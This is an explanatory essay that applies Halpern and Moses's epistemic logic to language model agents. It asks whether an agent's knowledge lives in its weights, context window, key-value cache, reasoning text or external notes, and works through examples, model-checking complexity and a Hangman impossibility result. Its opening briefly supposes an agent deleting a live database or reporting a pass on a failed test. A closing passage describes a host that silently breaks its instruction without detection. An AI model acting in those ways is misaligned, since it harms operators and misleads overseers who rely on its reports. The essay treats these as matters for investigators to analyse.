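# What counts as the state of a language model agent: weights, context window, cache and external memory

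## What it means to say that a language model agent knows something

A language model agent is a large language model coupled to a program that calls it repeatedly, carries out the commands in its output and feeds the results back to it as text. Companies use such agents to write software, run servers and search the web, sometimes for hours without a person watching. When an agent does damage, investigators usually want to establish what it knew, such as whether it knew that the database it deleted was the live one, or that a test had failed when it reported a pass.

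Computer scientists faced this kind of question decades ago with much simpler machines. Engineers who design computer networks find it hard to avoid talking about knowledge. They say that once a machine receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the machine at the other end is ready. In the 1980s and 1990s, a group of theorists defined this use of "knows" precisely by adapting an analysis of knowledge that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962. The framework goes back to Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, an earlier version of which dates from 1990.

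A machine's local state is the information it has at a given moment. The machine knows whatever is true in every possible history in which it could have had exactly that information.

Several things could count as a language model agent's information: the text the model is reading, the numbers it computes as it reads, the portion of those numbers that a server keeps for reuse, the text plus any notes the agent has saved, or the weights (the billions of numbers set during training). Whether the agent knows a given fact can depend on which of these we choose.

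### Runs, points and local states

A *global state* is a snapshot of the agent and its surroundings at one instant (Moses 2016, *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*). A *run* is one complete possible history, with a global state for time 0, another for time 1, and so on. A *point* is a run together with a time in it, written (r, t). The *run space* is the set of runs that one treats as possible (the technical literature mostly calls it a "system"). *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* gives the example of a poker game, where the runs could be all the possible deals and sequences of bids.

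Each global state consists of a *local state* for every agent and a state of the environment. An agent's local state is the information it has at that point, and the environment's state covers everything else. In poker, a player's local state might consist of her own cards and the bids so far, and the order of the undealt cards is part of the environment's state.

Two points are *indistinguishable* to an agent if it has the same local state at both. An agent *knows* p at a point if p is true at every point of the run space where it has that same local state. In symbols, write s(r, t) for the agent's local state at (r, t) and Kp for "the agent knows p". Then

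Kp holds at (r, t) exactly when p holds at every point (r′, t′) of the run space with s(r′, t′) = s(r, t).

A player who holds the ace of spades knows that nobody else has it, since no deal puts one card in two hands. She does not know that her hand is the best if some possible deal, with the same bids, gives her the same cards and somebody else better ones. The times t and t′ can differ, so an agent with no clock in its local state may be unable to tell an early point from a late one, and then it does not know what time it is.

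None of this settles what goes into the local state. Moses's rule of thumb is to include the local information that the agent may use when it decides what to do. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* (Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan, 2018) describes the state as all the information accessible to the agent. Even for an ordinary program, one analyst may choose the present contents of memory and another the whole sequence of events that the program has observed. Halpern and Moses also mention using only the program counter, which marks the next instruction. A state that draws finer distinctions gives the agent more knowledge. A local state also need not preserve the states before it, as *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* points out, so an agent can lose knowledge it once had.

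### A lamp with four points

Moses illustrates the definition with a bedside lamp, treating the switch as the agent. A small version of his example has two runs, one with a good bulb (G) and one with a dead bulb (D). In both, the switch is off at time 0 and on at time 1, which gives four points in total.

| Point | Bulb | Time | Local state of the switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | good | 0 | OFF | dark |
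| G1 | good | 1 | ON | lit |
| D0 | dead | 0 | OFF | dark |
| D1 | dead | 1 | ON | dark |

At G0 the switch knows whatever is true at every point where its local state is OFF, which means at both G0 and D0. The lamp is dark at both, so the switch knows that the lamp is dark. The bulb is good at G0 and dead at D0, so the switch does not know whether the bulb is good. At G1 the points with the same local state are G1 and D1. The lamp is lit at G1 but dark at D1, so at G1 the switch does not know that the lamp is lit.

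If we remove the dead bulb from the run space, G1 is the only remaining point with the state ON. The switch then knows at G1 that the lamp is lit, although nothing about the switch has changed.

Moses makes the same point with a message that Alice sends to Bob at time 1 and that Bob receives at time 2. If the run space also contains runs in which messages get lost or arrive late, Alice does not know at time 2 that Bob has the message. If every message in every run takes exactly one step, she does know, although the run itself is the same. What a machine knows also depends on the rules that the other machines follow. In another example, four machines in a row each hold a number, and the first, which holds 75, must print the largest. It receives one message, giving its neighbour's number as 100. If each machine passes along the larger of its own number and the one it received, this message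 is enough for the first machine to know the maximum. If each machine reports only its own number, the message is not enough, because a machine further down the row may hold 150.

Inspecting an agent's local state is generally not enough to determine what the agent knows. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* makes this point about tests for knowledge inside programs. Two investigators can have the same transcript of an agent's work and agree on which part of it was the agent's local state, but still disagree about what the agent knew because they disagree about what else could have happened.

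### Why this kind of knowledge is true, closed and transparent

Indistinguishability divides the points of a run space into groups, with every point in exactly one group. In the lamp example, the groups are {G0, D0} and {G1, D1}. An agent knows p at a point exactly when p is true at every point in that point's group. The logical properties of knowledge follow from this definition.

If an agent knows p, then p is true, because p holds at every point in the group, and the group includes the point where the agent actually is.

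Knowledge is also closed under logical consequence. If an agent knows p and knows that p implies q, then both hold at every point of the group. So q also holds at every point, and the agent knows q.

An agent that knows p also knows that it knows p. At G0 the switch knows that the lamp is dark. D0 is in the same group, so the switch knows it there too. "The switch knows that the lamp is dark" is therefore true at every point in the group, so the switch knows that it knows. Likewise, an agent that does not know p knows that it does not know p. At G1 the switch does not know that the lamp is lit, because the group also contains D1, where the lamp is not lit. The group is the same from D1, so the switch does not know it there either, and it therefore knows that it does not know. Knowledge is transparent to the agent in the sense that its local state determines what it knows, what it does not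 know, and what it knows about both.

Finally, every agent always knows any fact that is true at every point in the run space. In Halpern and Moses's extreme case, a machine has the same local state at every point, so it registers nothing, but it still knows all such facts.

Logicians call this package S5. Halpern and Moses derive it from the fact that having the same local state is an equivalence relation, meaning a relation that sorts things into groups in this way. Philosophers have long doubted S5 as an account of human knowledge, as Lomuscio and colleagues acknowledge. Much of the criticism concerns the claim that an agent always knows what it does not know, since people are ignorant of many things that have never crossed their minds. Lomuscio and colleagues keep S5 anyway, on the ground that it captures a notion of information that computer scientists and economists find useful.

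### Information, as distinct from belief and report

In this sense, saying that an agent knows p means that its local state contains enough information, given the run space, to rule out every case in which p is false. Moses describes this definition as "completely external", and the lamp switch shows how little it requires of the knower.

The definition can also credit an agent with an absurd amount of knowledge. Suppose an agent is reading a text that contains a 600-digit product of two large primes, and that text is its local state. The number and its factors are the same at every point with that text, so the agent knows the factors, although no practical method exists for finding them. Halpern and Moses accept this kind of result. Under their definition, a machine can know something without being aware of it or computing anything. They say that one often needs a definition that takes computing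 power into account when knowledge should reflect what a machine can actually do, and they deny that any single definition is the correct one. For some purposes it may be better to say that a machine knows only what appears explicitly in its database.

Halpern and Moses model a machine's beliefs as a set of statements that its history determines and that, unlike what it knows, may be false. A language model that confidently repeats a common error may believe it, in whatever sense such models believe things, but does not know it. A model that guesses right also does not know the answer if it could have been in the same local state when the answer was different. A model can also have the answer in its local state and still output the wrong one. Under the local-state definition of knowledge, it knew the answer but failed to use or report it.

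One reason to keep such a generous definition is that it sets a minimum for reliable action. Moses considers a cash machine that must pay out only to customers with good credit. When the machine loses contact with the bank, it has to turn Alice away, although her credit is excellent. Its local state would be the same if the customer had no credit, so a machine that paid Alice would pay that customer too. Moses proves more generally that if p is a necessary condition for an action, and the agent's local state determines whether it acts, then the agent must know p whenever it acts.

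Language models usually sample their output from a probability distribution, so the theorem does not apply to them as stated. A slightly modified argument still works, at least for conditions that the agent's choice does not itself affect. Suppose that an agent does not know p but has some chance of acting in its present local state. Because it does not know p, it has that same local state at some point where p is false. If the state fixes the chance of acting, the chance is the same there. If the run space also includes every outcome with a chance above zero, then in some possible run the agent acts while p is false, however capable the model is.

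### One cycle of a language model agent

We can identify candidates for an agent's local state by following the agent through a single turn and seeing what remains afterward. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer.

The cycle begins when the *scaffold*, the program around the model, assembles the text the model will read. For Codex, this text includes general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a message about file permissions and network access, a note of the current folder, and then the user's request, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold sends all of this to the server that runs the model, and sends it again on every later call. It does so because Codex keeps its requests stateless, which means that the scaffold keeps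 the list of messages and does not rely on the server to store the conversation.

The server converts the text into *tokens*, which are whole numbers standing for words or pieces of words. The *context window* is the sequence of tokens the model receives on a call, and its length is limited. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for the others. Tool definitions, tool results and the model's output count towards the limit.

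The *forward pass* is the computation that leads from the input tokens to probabilities for the next one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives a readable account of it. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second layer processes the result at that position. The weights specify what these layers do. They are the same for every token and the pass doesn't change them, so nothing the agent reads is stored in them.

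The reading changes the intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Most of them are needed only during the pass that produces them, and the server then discards them. The exceptions are the key and value vectors that each attention layer computes for each token. The key works as an index to the information at that position, and the value carries that information. The server stores these pairs in the *key-value cache* so that it can use them for later tokens without recomputing them. Each new token adds its own pairs to the cache.

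The cache can outlast the call, though usually not by much. When a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, the server can reuse the stored keys and values and compute only the rest. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache lasts five minutes by default, renewed with each use, or an hour at extra cost. OpenAI's documentation lists a minimum of 30 minutes for its newer models, with 12 hours as a paid option, and states that the cache holds keys and values but not the tokens themselves. Once an entry has expired, the server rebuilds it from the text.

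At the end of the pass, the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The server draws one token, adds it to the sequence, and makes no further use of the probabilities. The text therefore looks the same whether that token was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than another. The process repeats until the output is complete.

That output may be a reply to the user or a request to run a tool. In Bolin's example, the model outputs a request to run a command that prints the README file. The scaffold runs the command and appends the request, the result and the model's encrypted reasoning to its list of messages, and the next cycle starts. A command can also change things outside the text. If it edits a file, the file stays edited whatever later happens to the messages about it.

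As long as the scaffold only appends, the old text is an exact prefix of the new text, but on long jobs this does not last, and text is removed from the window during the run. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces its input with a shorter list of items that stands in for the conversation so far, a step known as *compaction*. According to Anthropic, chat interfaces can drop the oldest text first, and for some of its older models the server strips out earlier reasoning between user messages. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old tool results before the text reaches the model.

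### The server example

One example is enough to compare the candidates. An operator starts an agent on a long maintenance job. One of the first messages identifies the production server, the one that real customers depend on. This server is A in some runs and B in others, and the message is always correct. The weights, the scaffold and the other instructions are the same across all runs. Hundreds of tool calls later, the operator asks the agent which server is the production server.

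Both kinds of run have to be possible, because if every run were an A run, "the production server is A" would be true at every point and the agent would know it even with a blank local state. The message has to be true, because otherwise the agent could know its contents without knowing which server is in production. The work in between must not reveal which server is in production either. Suppose this work consists of reformatting documentation, and that for every A run there is a B run whose later text is identical except where the agent itself writes the server's name.

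The early message may still be in the context window when the question arrives, or the scaffold may have removed it by dropping the oldest text or replacing that text with a summary. The agent may have written the name in a notes file near the start, and if it did, it may or may not have opened the file since. The scaffold may also have the original message in a log on disk that the model cannot read.

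When the question arrives in a run where the production server is A, the agent knows that the server is A if and only if the agent's local state at that point does not occur at any point in a run where the server is B.

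## How the definition of state decides what counts as known

Suppose that, in the server example, the scaffold drops the early message and everything in which the agent wrote the server's name, and the operator then asks which server is in production. If the agent's local state is the text now in its window, the same state occurs in some B run, so the agent does not know that the server is A. If its local state is everything it has read since the job began, no B run contains that state, so the agent does know. When the two definitions disagree about the same moment in a run, the second credits the agent with more knowledge, because the text now in the window is part of everything the agent has read.

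### A finer state never loses a fact about the world

Let S and T be two definitions of the agent's local state, with values S(r, t) and T(r, t) at each point (r, t) of the run space. S *fixes* T if some function f gives T(r, t) = f(S(r, t)) at every point. In that case, S is at least as fine as T. For example, a whole transcript fixes its last page.

Let p be a fact about the world, such as which server is in production. If S fixes T, and the agent knows p under T at some point, then it also knows p under S at that point.

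To prove this, suppose that the agent knows p under T at (r, t). Take any point (r′, t′) where S has the same value as at (r, t). Since T is f applied to S, T also has the same value at both points. The agent knows p under T, so p is true at (r′, t′). Since (r′, t′) was any point that shares this value of S, the agent knows p under S at (r, t).

S either keeps each of T's groups of indistinguishable points whole or splits it into smaller groups. Whatever is true of every point in a group is also true of every point in any part of it.

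Conversely, if at every point the agent knows under S everything it knows under T, then S fixes T. Under T the agent always knows the current value of T, so it also knows that value under S. This means T must have the same value at any two points where S has the same value. So if neither of two definitions fixes the other, then under each there is some point at which the agent knows something it does not know under the other.

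The result fails for statements about the agent's own ignorance. Consider "the agent does not know that the production server is A", said of an agent whose window no longer contains the name. If the state is the window text, the sentence is true at every point with that text, so the agent knows it. If the state is everything the agent has read, the agent knows that the server is A, so the sentence is false and the agent cannot know it. The proof requires p to keep the same truth value at each point when we change the definition of state. A sentence containing "know" may not, because its meaning depends on that definition. The truth of "the text in the window does not settle that the server is A" does not depend on the definition, and the agent knows it under both.

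*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* limits its version of the comparison to *ground facts*, which are facts that do not explicitly involve anyone's knowledge. An investigator who moves to a finer definition of state can keep every finding that the agent knew something about the world, but has to recheck every finding that it lacked such knowledge.

### Which candidates fix which

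We can put the candidates for a language model agent's state in order if we assume that the weights and settings are the same at every point of the run space, that the model always computes the same numbers from the same text, and that the scaffold only adds to the window.

Because the weights are the same in every run, the text in the window determines the activations that the forward pass computes from it. The activations from a pass over the whole text include every key and value vector, so they also determine the cache. Any state determines the weights, since they never vary, but for the same reason the weights carry no information about which run the agent is in. An agent whose state is its weights therefore knows only what is true at every point in every run.

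External notes add nothing under these assumptions, provided that the agent alone writes them. Every command that wrote a note is still in the window, so the window text fixes the notes. It also fixes the agent's past, because each earlier window is an opening stretch of the present one. With an arrow for "fixes", the order is:

whole history ↔ text plus notes ↔ text → activations → cache → weights

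The arrows after "text" may also run backwards, depending on whether two different texts can ever produce the same activations or the same cache. This depends on the network, so we can't determine it from the logic of knowledge alone.

The text determines the activations only if every run uses the same weights and the arithmetic gives identical results on every machine. If the run space includes runs with different versions of the model, the same text can produce different activations, and the weights help distinguish one run from another. If the arithmetic varies slightly between machines, the activations can differ even between runs with identical text.

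Deletion has the largest effect, because once the scaffold removes text, the context window no longer determines the history. A notes file may contain a name that is no longer in the window, and cache entries computed before the removal may depend on the removed text. Several candidates for the state then determine neither one another nor the history, so by the converse result, each supports some knowledge that the others do not.

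### Present state, whole history and view functions

Theorists in the 1980s faced the same choice with simpler machines. Stan Rosenschein, who studied *situated automata* (machines embedded in an environment), based a machine's knowledge on its current internal state. Under this definition, a machine can forget. If two different sequences of messages lead to the same internal state, a machine in that state does not know which sequence it received.

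The alternative is the machine's complete history, which consists of its initial state and all the messages it has sent and received, in order. The history also includes any clock readings and the outcomes of any random choices. A machine with this state never entirely forgets. At four o'clock it no longer knows that its clock reads three, since that is now false, but it still knows that it knew this earlier.

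Halpern and Moses allow either choice with a *view function*, which assigns each machine a view at every point to serve as its local state. They cite similar definitions by other early authors, including Rohit Parikh and R. Ramanujam. The only restriction is that the complete history must determine the view, so a machine cannot know more than its complete history allows. The complete history is therefore the finest view, and by the comparison result no other view gives a machine more knowledge of ground facts.

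That makes the complete history useful for proving that something is impossible. A machine that cannot act correctly with everything it has ever observed cannot do so with less. If the name of the production server never reached the agent in any form, no definition of state supports the claim that the agent knew it. Finding that the complete history contains enough information is much weaker evidence about what a language model agent knows or can do, because the history includes text that the model can no longer read.

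### Three definitions on one short run

Later work on automatic verification mostly uses three definitions of state. Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden present all three in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*. The *observational* state is what the agent observes now. The *clock* state is the current observation and the time. The *synchronous perfect recall* state is the sequence of all the agent's observations so far, one for each tick of the clock.

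A simplified server example shows the difference between them. The scaffold calls the model four times, at times 0, 1, 2 and 3, and passes it only the newest message each time. In every run, a backup finishes at time 2.

| Time | Message in the A run | Message in the B run | Backup finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Production is A | Production is B | no |
| 1 | Reformat the next page | Reformat the next page | no |
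| 2 | Reformat the next page | Reformat the next page | yes |
| 3 | Which server is in production? | Which server is in production? | yes |

Writing A2 for time 2 in the A run, and so on, we can work out what the agent knows at A2.

| Definition | Local state at A2 | Points with that state | Knows the backup has finished | Knows the server is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | "Reformat the next page" | A1, A2, B1, B2 | no | no |
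| Clock | time 2, "Reformat the next page" | A2, B2 | yes | no |
| Perfect recall | all three messages so far | A2 | yes | yes |

The perfect recall state determines the clock state, since its length gives the time and its last item gives the present observation. The clock state in turn determines the observational state. The agent's knowledge of the world therefore never shrinks as one reads down the table, but its knowledge of its own ignorance can. Under the observational and clock definitions, the agent knows that it does not know which server is in production, whereas under perfect recall it knows which server it is.

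At time 3 the observational agent knows that the backup has finished, even though it has no clock, because the question arrives only at time 3. An agent can identify the time without a clock if it observes something that happens only at that time.

Most scaffolds, like Codex, send the accumulated text on every call. As long as the window still holds all of that text, the current observation contains all the earlier ones, so the three definitions coincide. They differ once the scaffold starts to remove text.

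### What each definition costs to check

A *model checker* is a program that takes a finite description of a system and a formula about it, and decides whether the formula holds at the start of every run. The formula might be that the agent will eventually know which server is in production. How hard this is to decide depends heavily on the definition of state.

Engelhardt and colleagues show that the problem is in PSPACE for the observational and clock states, so the memory needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. This holds for any number of agents, and even for formulas about *common knowledge* (everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end).

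Under perfect recall, the difficulty of the problem depends on the number of agents. With one agent, it is still in PSPACE. For two or more, van der Meyden and Shilov had earlier shown that it is solvable in principle but *non-elementary*, meaning that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the running time. In their algorithm, the number of stacked exponentials is the depth to which the formula nests one "knows" inside another. With common knowledge added, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly. However, if the agents communicate only by broadcasting to everybody, the problem is again in PSPACE.

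Checking a single agent takes relatively little computation, even if its memory keeps growing, because the checker can replace the agent's history with the set of system states that the history leaves possible. At each step, the checker works out which states could follow and discards those that do not fit the new observation. A system with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets, however long the run, and the current set determines what the agent knows about the present and the future. When there are several agents, the checker must also track what each considers possible about the others' sets, and then about their sets of sets, with each level adding another exponential to the computation.

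For formulas about time alone, the work of checking a fixed formula grows only linearly with the size of the system. But Engelhardt and colleagues construct a fixed formula about a single agent with perfect recall for which the problem is PSPACE-hard in the size of the system. Formulas of interest are usually short and systems are often very large, so this result can matter more than PSPACE membership.

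The definition of state also affects how hard formulas are to check when they can refer to alternative futures. CTL, a standard logic of this kind without "knows", can be checked in polynomial time. Huang and van der Meyden (2010), in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*, show that adding knowledge under the clock definition makes the problem PSPACE-complete, while adding it under the observational definition does not raise the complexity. They still argue for the clock definition because real systems use clocks, for instance to give up on a reply after a set time, and the observational state omits this information. Software has tended to use the definition that is easier to check. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, list four model checkers, of which three handle only the observational state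 and one, MCK, handles all three definitions.

Because language models sample their outputs, one would often rather ask how probable a fact is given the agent's state, but this is even harder to determine. Huang and Kwiatkowska report in *Model Checking Probabilistic Knowledge* that the problem is undecidable for agents with memory, even for a simple formula about one agent. In *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, Van der Meyden and Patra (2015) find that mild extensions of the solvable cases are undecidable under both the clock and the perfect recall definitions. Under perfect recall, letting formulas refer indefinitely far into the future is enough to make the problem undecidable.

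These limits apply to programs that must cover every run of a system for unlimited time. An investigator only has to compare states to determine what an agent knew at one moment, relative to a finite set of runs.

### When a candidate is too coarse

Checking may take less work with a coarse state, which may be a reason to prefer one, but this is not evidence that the state is right for a given agent. The agent's behaviour provides some evidence. Moses's rule of thumb is that the local state should hold the information the agent may use in choosing its actions. By this rule, a candidate state is wrong if the agent's actions depend on something the state leaves out.

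His *knowledge of preconditions* principle makes this exact. If an agent acts only when p is true, and its local state determines whether it acts, then it knows p whenever it acts. This theorem underlies the example of the cash machine that turns Alice away.

Moses applies the principle to a jellyfish that never stings its own flesh. The cell that fires the sting must know that it is not touching the jellyfish's own body, so the animal must have some mechanism for telling its own body from other things. Moses is inferring from reliable behaviour that the information it requires must be present somewhere.

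We can use the same inference to show that a candidate state T is too coarse. Suppose the agent performs an action only when p is true, but under T there is a point where it performs the action without knowing p. Then there is another point with the same value of T where p is false, so the agent does not perform the action there. Since the agent behaves differently at two points with the same value of T, its behaviour must depend on something outside T.

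If the agent always answers "A" in A runs and "B" in B runs, even though the window text is identical in both when the question is asked, then the window text cannot be the agent's whole state. An investigator would then look for another route by which the name could have reached the answer, such as cache entries left over from before the deletion. The weights cannot be the whole state either, because they are the same in every run and so cannot explain why the answers differ.

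A definition of state can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose the state includes both the window text and a log on the scaffold's disk that the model cannot read. This larger state still determines everything the agent does, so no behaviour can reveal the mistake, but under this definition the agent counts as knowing whatever the log contains. Excluding the log requires Moses's rule of thumb, which rules it out because it is not information that the agent may use.

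The test also depends on the run space. If the investigator wrongly believes that a certain window text can occur in B runs, the agent's correct answers will seem to need an explanation that they do not need. It is safer to run the agent repeatedly with the same candidate state while varying the fact.

### Agents that sample and sometimes guess

An agent that samples its output may answer "A" one time and "B" another from the same state. It may also be right by luck. We therefore have to replace "the state determines the action" with a condition on probabilities.

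In *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020), a randomising agent's protocol assigns a probability to each possible action in each local state. A state T is *sufficient* if its value fixes the probabilities of the agent's next output, regardless of anything else in the past. If the agent can have the same value of T after two different pasts but different probabilities of answering "A", then T is not sufficient.

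Suppose a fair coin decides whether the production server is A or B, and the window text contains no information about the result when the agent is asked which server is in production. If that text is a sufficient state, the agent answers "A" with the same probability q whichever server is in production, so its chance of being right is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. A single correct answer would therefore not show that the text is insufficient. But if the agent answers correctly in 18 of 20 independent runs, the text is very probably not sufficient, because guessing would do at least that well only about once in 5,000 attempts.

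Zamir and Moses generalise this calculation. They define an agent's *degree of belief* in p as the probability of p given its local state. They prove that the agent's average degree of belief in p when it performs an action equals the proportion of those occasions on which p is true. If the agent is right in 90 per cent of the runs in which it answers "A", the probability that "A" is correct, given a sufficient state, must average 0.9 over those runs, so a candidate state for which this probability is always ½ cannot be sufficient.

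Their main example shows why the theorem refers to an average. Alice wants to fire at the same moment as Bob and sends him two messages, each with a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. Bob fires if at least one arrives, and he sends back "Yes" or "No", which has the same chance of getting lost. Alice fires in any case.

| What Alice receives | Probability | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
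|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

Her average degree of belief that Bob will fire is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which is exactly how often he fires with her. But in nine runs out of a thousand she fires while certain that he will not. If she held back in those runs, her success rate would rise to about 0.999. An agent can therefore have a good record and still occasionally act against its own information.

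The theorem does limit how often an agent can act with a low degree of belief in p. If p is true at least 99 per cent of the time when an agent acts, then its degree of belief in p is at least 0.9 on at least 90 per cent of those occasions. The theorem would not hold if the 0.9 threshold for belief were replaced with the success rate, meaning how often p is true when the agent acts. Zamir and Moses construct cases in which, for example, the success rate is 95 per cent but the agent's degree of belief is 0.95 or more in only 1 per cent of runs. In the other 99 per cent it is just under 0.95.

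The theorem requires that, given the agent's local state, whether p is true is independent of whether the agent performs the action. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide between answering "A" and answering "B", and p is "the agent is answering 'A'". Whenever it answers "A", p is true, but given its state before the toss, p had a probability of only ½. The action itself makes p true, so this mismatch does not show that anything is missing from the state. Zamir and Moses show that the condition holds whenever the run up to the moment of action already settles whether p is true. The run up to that moment settles which server is the production server, but it may not settle whether the agent's next command will succeed.

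Rejecting T does not show that the agent knows p under some better definition. Suppose the agent keeps the server's name in a notes file that another program corrupts in one run in ten, swapping A for B without leaving a trace. If the agent reads the file and repeats the name, it will be right 90 per cent of the time, and any state that omits the file's contents will fail the test. But the same contents also occur in runs with the other server, so the agent does not know which server is in production. Beating chance shows that the agent's state carries information about p, but to know p the agent must have a state that occurs only when p is true.

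Sufficiency for the next output is also a weak requirement. The next-token probabilities at the end of the forward pass meet it trivially. While the agent is reformatting documentation, those probabilities could be identical in A runs and B runs, even though the server's name is still in the window and the agent would give it correctly if asked. To support judgements about what the agent knew during that work, a state must also fix the probabilities of the agent's later outputs, given whatever it reads later. With fixed weights and settings, the text in the window meets this stronger requirement as long as the scaffold only adds to it and the model draws on nothing else.

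## The text in the context window as the state

With fixed weights and settings, the text in the window determines the probabilities of the model's next token, whatever happened earlier in the run. That text is therefore a sufficient state, provided that the server does not reuse cached values computed from text no longer in the window.

Model providers describe their services in much the same way. OpenAI's *conversation state* guide calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". A developer can also send only the newest message with a pointer to the previous response, and OpenAI's server then supplies the earlier material. OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens as input, so this option does not give the model a memory separate from its text.

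This candidate also fits Moses's rule of thumb, because it covers only what the model can draw on to produce its next output. It is practical too, because an investigator who has the exact text can send it to the same model a hundred times and count the answers. But the exact text is hard to get, because usually nobody outside the developer sees all of it.

### What the model receives and what people can read

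The context window holds the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tool definitions, the messages, the tool results and, usually, *reasoning text*, in which the model works through the problem before it answers. The reasoning tokens are separate from the reply but also take up space in the window.

Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the model's raw reasoning to the developer. The developer instead gets either a summary or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back on the next call. A different model writes the summary, which the model that did the reasoning never receives. OpenAI's reasoning items are also opaque to the developer.

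| Text | Does the model receive it? | Can the person running the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool definitions, messages, tool results | yes | yes |
| Notices of remaining window space, on some Claude models | yes | the server adds them, and the developer never sends them |
| Raw reasoning from the current turn | yes | no |
| Raw reasoning from earlier turns | depends on the model and settings | no |
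| Summary of the reasoning | no | yes, if requested |

The scaffold's request can also contain more than the model receives. With one OpenAI setting, old reasoning items stay in the request, but the server leaves them out of the model's input. Less obviously, text can drop out between requests. When a developer chains responses together, a developer message in the first input stays in the history, but top-level instructions apply only to the request that contains them. If an operator names the production server in those instructions on the first request and omits them on the second, the model doesn't receive the name on the second request unless it appears elsewhere in the history.

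Under this definition, the local state is the token sequence the model receives. A saved chat can be identical at two points where this sequence differs, so it may not show what information the agent had.

### Which reasoning text survives between turns

A *turn* here runs from one user message to the end of the agent's response, and it can include hundreds of tool calls. On the models described below, reasoning written earlier in a turn normally stays available until the turn ends. Whether it stays available after that by default depends on the model.

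| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns, by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | kept |
| Earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku models up to 4.5 | dropped |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models | kept |
| OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 | dropped |

This is a recent change. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, from when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, describes reasoning tokens simply as discarded between steps of a conversation. With open-weight models, whoever runs the model chooses whether to keep earlier reasoning. Fireworks AI, which hosts such models, offers a setting for this on Qwen 3.6 and 3.8.

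Reasoning can be lost even where the default is to keep it. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only from their own model family. Moving a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 drops the earlier reasoning, but moving it the other way on Anthropic's own service keeps it. On Anthropic's newest models, editing an earlier message can make the server reject the reasoning that follows it. Anthropic lets developers get past this error by dropping the affected reasoning, and the response then lists what the model did not see. OpenAI's responses also report which retention mode applied, so an investigator can check it.

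If a model's old reasoning is dropped when a new user message arrives, asking the agent a question can remove the information it needs to answer. Suppose an agent works out during a series of tool calls that a backup is corrupt, and writes this only in its reasoning. That reasoning stays in its context window for the rest of the turn. When the operator then asks about the backup, the server strips the reasoning before the model reads the question. Unless something else in the window shows that the backup is corrupt, the agent no longer knows it.

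### A secret word that the model cannot keep

Hangman can be used to test for this kind of loss. The host picks a secret word and shows a blank for each letter, then fills in the blanks where the player's guessed letters occur. When a language model hosts the game and its reasoning is not kept after each turn, it loses the word it picked.

Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can’t Play Hangman*, argue that no such host can play properly. They define a *public-only chat agent* as one that draws its reply from a probability distribution π(· | H, x) that depends only on H, the public conversation up to the previous round, and x, the user's latest message.

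The task begins with the agent privately choosing a secret s from some set with at least two members. After that, a rule R fixes the correct reply R(s, H, x) in each round. In Hangman, the rule gives the positions of the guessed letter in the word. Two requirements apply to the agent:

- *Consistency*: for some fixed secret s, the agent's reply in every round is R(s, H, x).
- *Secrecy*: until the rules of the game have narrowed the secret down to one possibility, the public conversation remains compatible with at least one other secret.

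The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both. To prove it, take a moment when two secrets, s and s′, are both compatible with the conversation, and a question x to which they require different replies. The agent has the same text whichever secret is the true one, so it has the same distribution over replies. Even if the agent randomises, that distribution can't produce the required reply with certainty in both cases.

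In terms of runs and points, s and s′ are the secrets in two runs that have reached the same public text. A public-only agent has only that text as its local state, so it cannot distinguish the two points and does not know its own secret. This result closely resembles the earlier argument about the cash machine.

### Agents that satisfy both definitions

The proof has a gap, which a simple host exposes. Suppose a model always picks "planet" and answers every guess accordingly. It needs no memory beyond the public conversation, because its weights and the opening request lead it to the same word each time. Its replies always match one fixed secret, so it is consistent. Early in the game, many other six-letter words still fit the clues, so it also satisfies secrecy as defined. Another host could vary its word from game to game by computing it from the exact wording of the player's opening message,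 and could recompute it from the public text whenever necessary.

The proof fails for these hosts because it assumes that a host could have chosen any word that the *clues* allow. If a host always picks "planet", the secret is the same in every run. The run space therefore does not contain two points with the same text and different secrets, which the argument requires.

A host can also get around the definitions by improvising. At each turn it invents a new word that fits the clues so far and answers from that word. The last word it invents also fits all its earlier replies, so at the end of the game there is some word for which every reply was correct, which is all that consistency, as worded, requires. The improviser breaks the instruction to choose a word at the start, but neither definition covers this, and a player who sees only one game cannot detect it.

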